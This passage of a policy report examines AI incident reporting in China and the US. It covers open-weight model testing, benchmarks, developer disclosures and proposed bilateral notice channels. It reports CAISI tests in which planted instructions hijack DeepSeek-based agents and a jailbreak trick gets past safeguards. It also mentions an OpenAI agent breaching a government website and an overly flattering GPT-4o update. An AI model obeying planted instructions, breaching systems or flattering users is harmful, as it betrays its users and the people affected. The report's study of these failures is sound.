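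So other developers had an independent account of the break-in within weeks. OpenAI had little reason to expect secrecy, because the victim was another company that was free to speak. The lawsuit may also make other companies more wary of documenting their own failures, for the reason McGregor gives.

Publicity about another case preceded a change in policy. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian health department website in June 2026, and by 10 November the prime minister had announced an AI safety regulator that would require rapid incident reporting, according to the OECD. An investigation or a new regulator doesn't show whether either case led to lasting repairs.

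### How much of the silence is political?

Political control removes some news of AI failures in China, such as the deleted posts about the 2024 Aito crash. But China's 5.9% share of AIAAIC's incidents is weak evidence of censorship, because India's share was smaller, Kosovo's entries multiplied once an editor searched for incidents there, and companies in any country rarely disclose their failures voluntarily.

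Researchers could separate some of these causes. Chinese speakers could search local news the way Atherton searched Kosovo's, perhaps starting with the articles collected for RiskNet. If they found incidents that the databases lack, the cause would be language or lack of effort, since Chinese censors had let the reports stand. To measure deletion, researchers could repeat King and colleagues' 2011 study with posts about AI failures.

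Neither method would find failures that people were too frightened to post about or that a company had kept to itself. Outsiders cannot tell whether fear or company secrecy has kept a failure hidden. Until someone does this work, the databases support only the conclusion that China has more AI incidents than they record, which is also true of the United States.

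## Finding failures through model tests and notices between governments

The incident databases can list only failures that someone has published. Researchers can find flaws by testing a model, and one government can warn another without telling the press. Either route could reveal failures that a country's newspapers may not report.

### What released weights let outsiders check

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. Chinese companies including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough computing power can run and test a copy. The company can't see the tester's questions, cut off access or change the model during the test, and others can repeat the test to check the result.

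Researchers at Peking University found that a harmless phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree made DeepSeek's R1 model reason endlessly. Random characters could do the same. A Chinese cybersecurity platform covered the discovery, according to ChinAI, but outsiders could have found and confirmed the fault even if nobody in China had mentioned it.

Tests of released weights miss much of what an incident report would contain. A hospital may add its own instructions and filters or connect the model to patient records, and outsiders can't download the resulting system to test it. Rare failures are also hard to catch. If a model answers 1,000 test questions without a dangerous mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million consultations would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers. The test also can't show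 whether any of those answers would hurt a patient.

Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally. Their access to other models depends on companies continuing to publish the weights. China had new export controls on AI by late October 2026, but the consultancy Concordia AI (2026) concluded that they did not mean the end of open weights.

### American tests of Chinese models

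The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. It downloaded the weights, ran them on its own servers and gave the same tests to American models.

One test measured agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which planted text gives an AI agent instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents built on leading American models. In another test, CAISI made openly malicious requests using a common trick for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of them, compared with 8% for the American models.

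CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American AI to win customers from Chinese AI, and that is a reason for caution about its choice of tests. But the model's weights are public, so a sceptic in Beijing can run similar tests on it. The results are over a year old, and DeepSeek has released newer models.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American ones. If a model answered truthfully about a banned subject, American testers could count the answer as a success and Chinese testers could count it as a failure. China's technical standards for generative AI treat departures from Party-approved narratives as a security risk, according to research described in *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) by HRIC, a human rights group that ran its own test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The two sides have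 less reason to disagree about hijacked agents.

### Chinese tests of Chinese models

Some of the most regular testing of Chinese models takes place in China. Concordia AI runs a monitoring platform that tests models for dangerous abilities and for the strength of their safeguards, then combines the two results into a risk index. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control.

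An early edition, summarised in *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, reported how much the highest index reached by any model had risen in a year:

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological weapons | 38% |
| Cyberattacks | 31% |
| Chemical weapons | 17% |

A running maximum can never fall, and a single bad model can raise it, so these figures don't describe the typical model. The platform also compares companies by name. In its results, the GPT and Claude families stayed at low risk, while cyber risk for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and then declined. A Chinese organisation can evidently publish an unfavourable comparison of leading Chinese models with American ones.

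The platform's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. Concordia launched version 2.0 in Shanghai on 19 July and reported in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Such an index can rise because models have become more capable, even if they refuse dangerous requests as often as before, so the increase does not mean that accidents had become several times as common.

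The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab has also published a risk framework with Concordia, along with test results, as AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes. The framework sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no model should cross. No model crossed a red line in the 2025 tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates this work and adds ways to reduce the risks, which comes closer to correcting failures than reporting scores alone.

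### Results without names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry, runs the main state-backed benchmark. In July 2025 it released safety results for 15 models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. ChinAI, which reviewed CAICT's report, found that most of the results were anonymous.

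Even when results are anonymous, a developer or regulator can see that the problem is widespread, because 11 of the 15 models posed at least a medium risk. Companies may also cooperate more readily if bad scores won't be publicized under their names. CAICT recruits participants through an industry alliance, and in 2026 it invited companies to register for tests in June and July.

But a customer can't avoid a high-risk model without knowing which one it is. Anonymity can also cast suspicion on the wrong company. If CAICT had picked the two high-risk models at random from the 15, there would have been an 86% chance that at least one was Alibaba's, because Alibaba had the most models in the test.

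Missing details make some results hard to use. CAICT reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200% when testers tried to provoke it. Without the original rate, a reader can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

CAICT knows the names, so it or the ministry can put pressure on a company privately. But in the experiment by Buntaine and colleagues, public complaints about polluters worked much better than private ones. AI companies may respond differently, but the result suggests that anonymity weakens the pressure on them. CAICT could strengthen it by giving each company a fixed period to repair a fault, then publishing the model's name and the result of a second test.

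### What developers disclose about themselves

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers on their safety practices. One of its indicators covers serious incidents and uses evidence up to October 2025.

| Developer | Commitment to notify a government | Public reports on misuse of its AI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, if a model needs more than a set level of protection | Two in 2025 |
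| OpenAI | None found | Eight from February 2024 to October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | "Aims" to share information if a model poses a serious risk to the public | One in January 2025 |
| Meta | None found | None on frontier models |
| xAI | None found | None found |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba | Legal duty to report illegal content and misuse | None listed |
| Z.ai | The same legal duty, plus a 24-hour contact protocol with agencies | None listed |

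The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers. Three had published reports on misuse, but those mostly describe what hackers and propagandists tried to do with their products. Companies can write about attackers they have caught more easily than about their own faults. OpenAI did tell the institute that it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o after finding the model too flattering.

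Z.ai told the institute that it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, had tested this within the past year and had held a live emergency drill. These are the company's own statements, and they describe its readiness to correct a failure, not any failure that has occurred.

The institute published a newer index in July 2026. Two Chinese companies (Alibaba and DeepSeek), one American company (xAI) and one French company (Mistral) did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Western developers publish more than Chinese ones, but the difference is mainly in reports about other people's misuse.

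### Proposals for a notice between Washington and Beijing

Governments have their own reason to want to know about AI failures abroad. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a Tsinghua University collection, that a government may mistake another country's malfunctioning system for an attack.

An American error reportedly almost caused a clash in spring 2026. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) relays a CNN report that US military analysts used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons components bound for Iran. Aircraft had already taken off when a senior analyst noticed the intelligence was baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, so the public learned of the near miss from journalists.

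*Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, an undated policy memo, would have each government notify the other within 48 hours of a serious incident. *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System* sets three triggers, any of which is enough:

- death or serious harm to more than one person
- economic losses above $200,000
- a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure lasting more than an hour

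The notice would contain a model card (a standard description of the model) and a short summary of what went wrong, whether the problem was contained, the effects and the next steps. A joint group of developers from both countries would review the reports.

These triggers would cover many local accidents but miss some dangerous events. The Xiaomi crash that killed three students would qualify if the driving software had caused it, even though Xiaomi doesn't sell cars in the United States. The false report about the cargo ship would not qualify, because nobody was hurt. The financial trigger of $200,000, about 1.4 million yuan, is also lower than China's domestic one, since network operators don't have to report a loss under 5 million yuan to the Chinese authorities. The Chinese government could therefore be expected to notify the United States of incidents that companies didn't have to report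 to it.

In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose a narrower scope. Notices would cover only sudden events that endanger life or property and need an urgent, large-scale response, such as a malfunctioning autonomous system or criminals stealing a powerful model's weights. They would not cover attacks clearly attributed to a state, or gradual problems such as a slow decline in a model's performance.

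Both proposals make notices voluntary. Under the memo's proposal, they would also be confidential and non-punitive, because neither government trusts the other and each would fear that an admission might be used against it. Karson and Koh add that a channel with no enforceable commitments gives neither side an advantage or much to bargain over. Confidential reporting in aviation addresses the same fear of admissions being used against those who make them, but NASA can promise a pilot that the regulator won't use the report, and nobody can make that promise to a government that fears sanctions.

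Confidentiality would also stop most of the people who could use the lessons from learning them. The memo's joint group might tell its members' companies about a fault, but a hospital using the same model would hear nothing unless a government decided to warn it.

Some Chinese commentators want firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, says the two countries should agree on which events to report, how fast, what to share and what happens if one of them doesn't comply. It argues that without notices, there will be no collection of cases from which to learn how risks develop. This is an argument for compiling incidents, which a hotline used only for emergencies would not do.

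### Where the official talks stand

The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue* (2026) noted that the official Chinese announcement gave no details of the dialogue's scope.

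The United States and China discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. Six days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, they formally announced their AI dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026" and the Chinese government said "in November 2026".

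On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Shenzhen summit that month would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the plans included a direct channel for alerts and the sharing of methods for testing models. A week later, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

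After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) does not mention the incident channel. It isn't clear whether the separate November session took place, so the channel remains an agreement in principle with no published rules.

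Which office handles the notices matters as much as the rules. The memo would send them through the two countries' AI safety institutes. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that China's, CnAISDA, was mainly a coalition for representing China abroad and advising the government, and did not appear to be set up to test frontier models. Karson and Koh suggest the foreign ministry and the internet regulator, which already receives domestic incident reports, for China, and the State Department and CAISI for the United States.

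A hotline also has to work when relations are bad. Karson and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 air collision near Hainan. A call on the separate defence line requires 48 hours' notice, which is as long as the memo's entire reporting window. Karson and Koh recommend regular exchanges outside emergencies, so that officials know whom to call and have practised calling them.

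### Lessons from nuclear accidents and epidemics

Governments have made similar promises before. They adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. The World Health Organization's members revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after SARS. China and the United States joined both.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | AI memo |
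|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release of radiation that could matter for safety in another country | Any case of four listed diseases, or an event that meets two of four criteria, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad | Harm above a set level |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state assesses the event | 48 hours after the incident |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
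| Role for outside reports | None before a state gives notice | WHO may ask a state to verify them | None |

Neither treaty imposes a penalty on a state that stays silent. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, most likely to Mayak, the plant where the Kyshtym tank had exploded 60 years earlier. Russia denied that there had been an accident there, no country has accepted responsibility, and outsiders never got an account of what had failed. The amounts were too small to endanger people elsewhere in Europe, so the convention may not have required a notice.

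The health regulations deal with this problem more directly. The WHO can act on news stories and other unofficial reports, and a state must respond within 24 hours when asked about one. The WHO learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from public sources, asked China about them on 1 January 2020, and received information on 3 January. That information did not yet confirm that the virus was spreading between people.

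The regulations also show why "non-punitive" is hard to guarantee. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. Those governments presumably meant to protect their own people, but South Africa still suffered for reporting promptly. If China announced a dangerous fault in a popular open model, foreign companies would have good reason to stop using it, whatever their governments had promised.

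### When officials hide failures from their own government

A government can report only the incidents it knows about. The 24-hour deadline in the health regulations starts only when the state has assessed an event, so a city that keeps cases out of the national system also delays the international notice. A channel for AI incidents would have the same weakness. If a hospital conceals an accident from the province, the Chinese government could fully keep its promise to the United States without reporting the accident.

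Karson and Koh accept that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but argue that AI is advancing too fast to wait for that reporting to mature. A channel between the governments would still carry whatever each one did know. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* is more sceptical. It argues that without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise action, an agreement between leaders produces a channel "rather than a process".

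Another reply is that outside detection makes hiding failures riskier. Let b be what someone gains by hiding a failure, d the chance that outsiders discover it, and L the loss if they do. Hiding is worthwhile only if b is greater than d × L. To use invented numbers, if b is 10 and L is 40, hiding is worthwhile only when the chance of discovery is below 25%. Suppose outsiders have a 60% chance of finding a serious flaw in an open model that thousands of people test, but only a 5% chance of learning about an accident in one hospital. It would then be worthwhile to hide the accident but not the flaw.

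The argument also assumes that whoever hides the failure bears the loss. If foreign researchers reveal a fault, Beijing may be embarrassed, but the local official who concealed the first injuries may have moved to another job. The central government would have to trace the concealment and punish it, so it would still face the problem of monitoring its own officials.

If CAISI found a dangerous flaw in a Chinese open model, it could also use the channel to tell Beijing and send the prompts needed to reproduce the flaw. Chinese officials would then learn of it without depending on the company or the province, and CAICT could check it on its own copy of the model. Chinese testers could do the same for American models with published weights. Because such flaws can be useful to spies, both governments would have to decide in advance which kinds they would always share.
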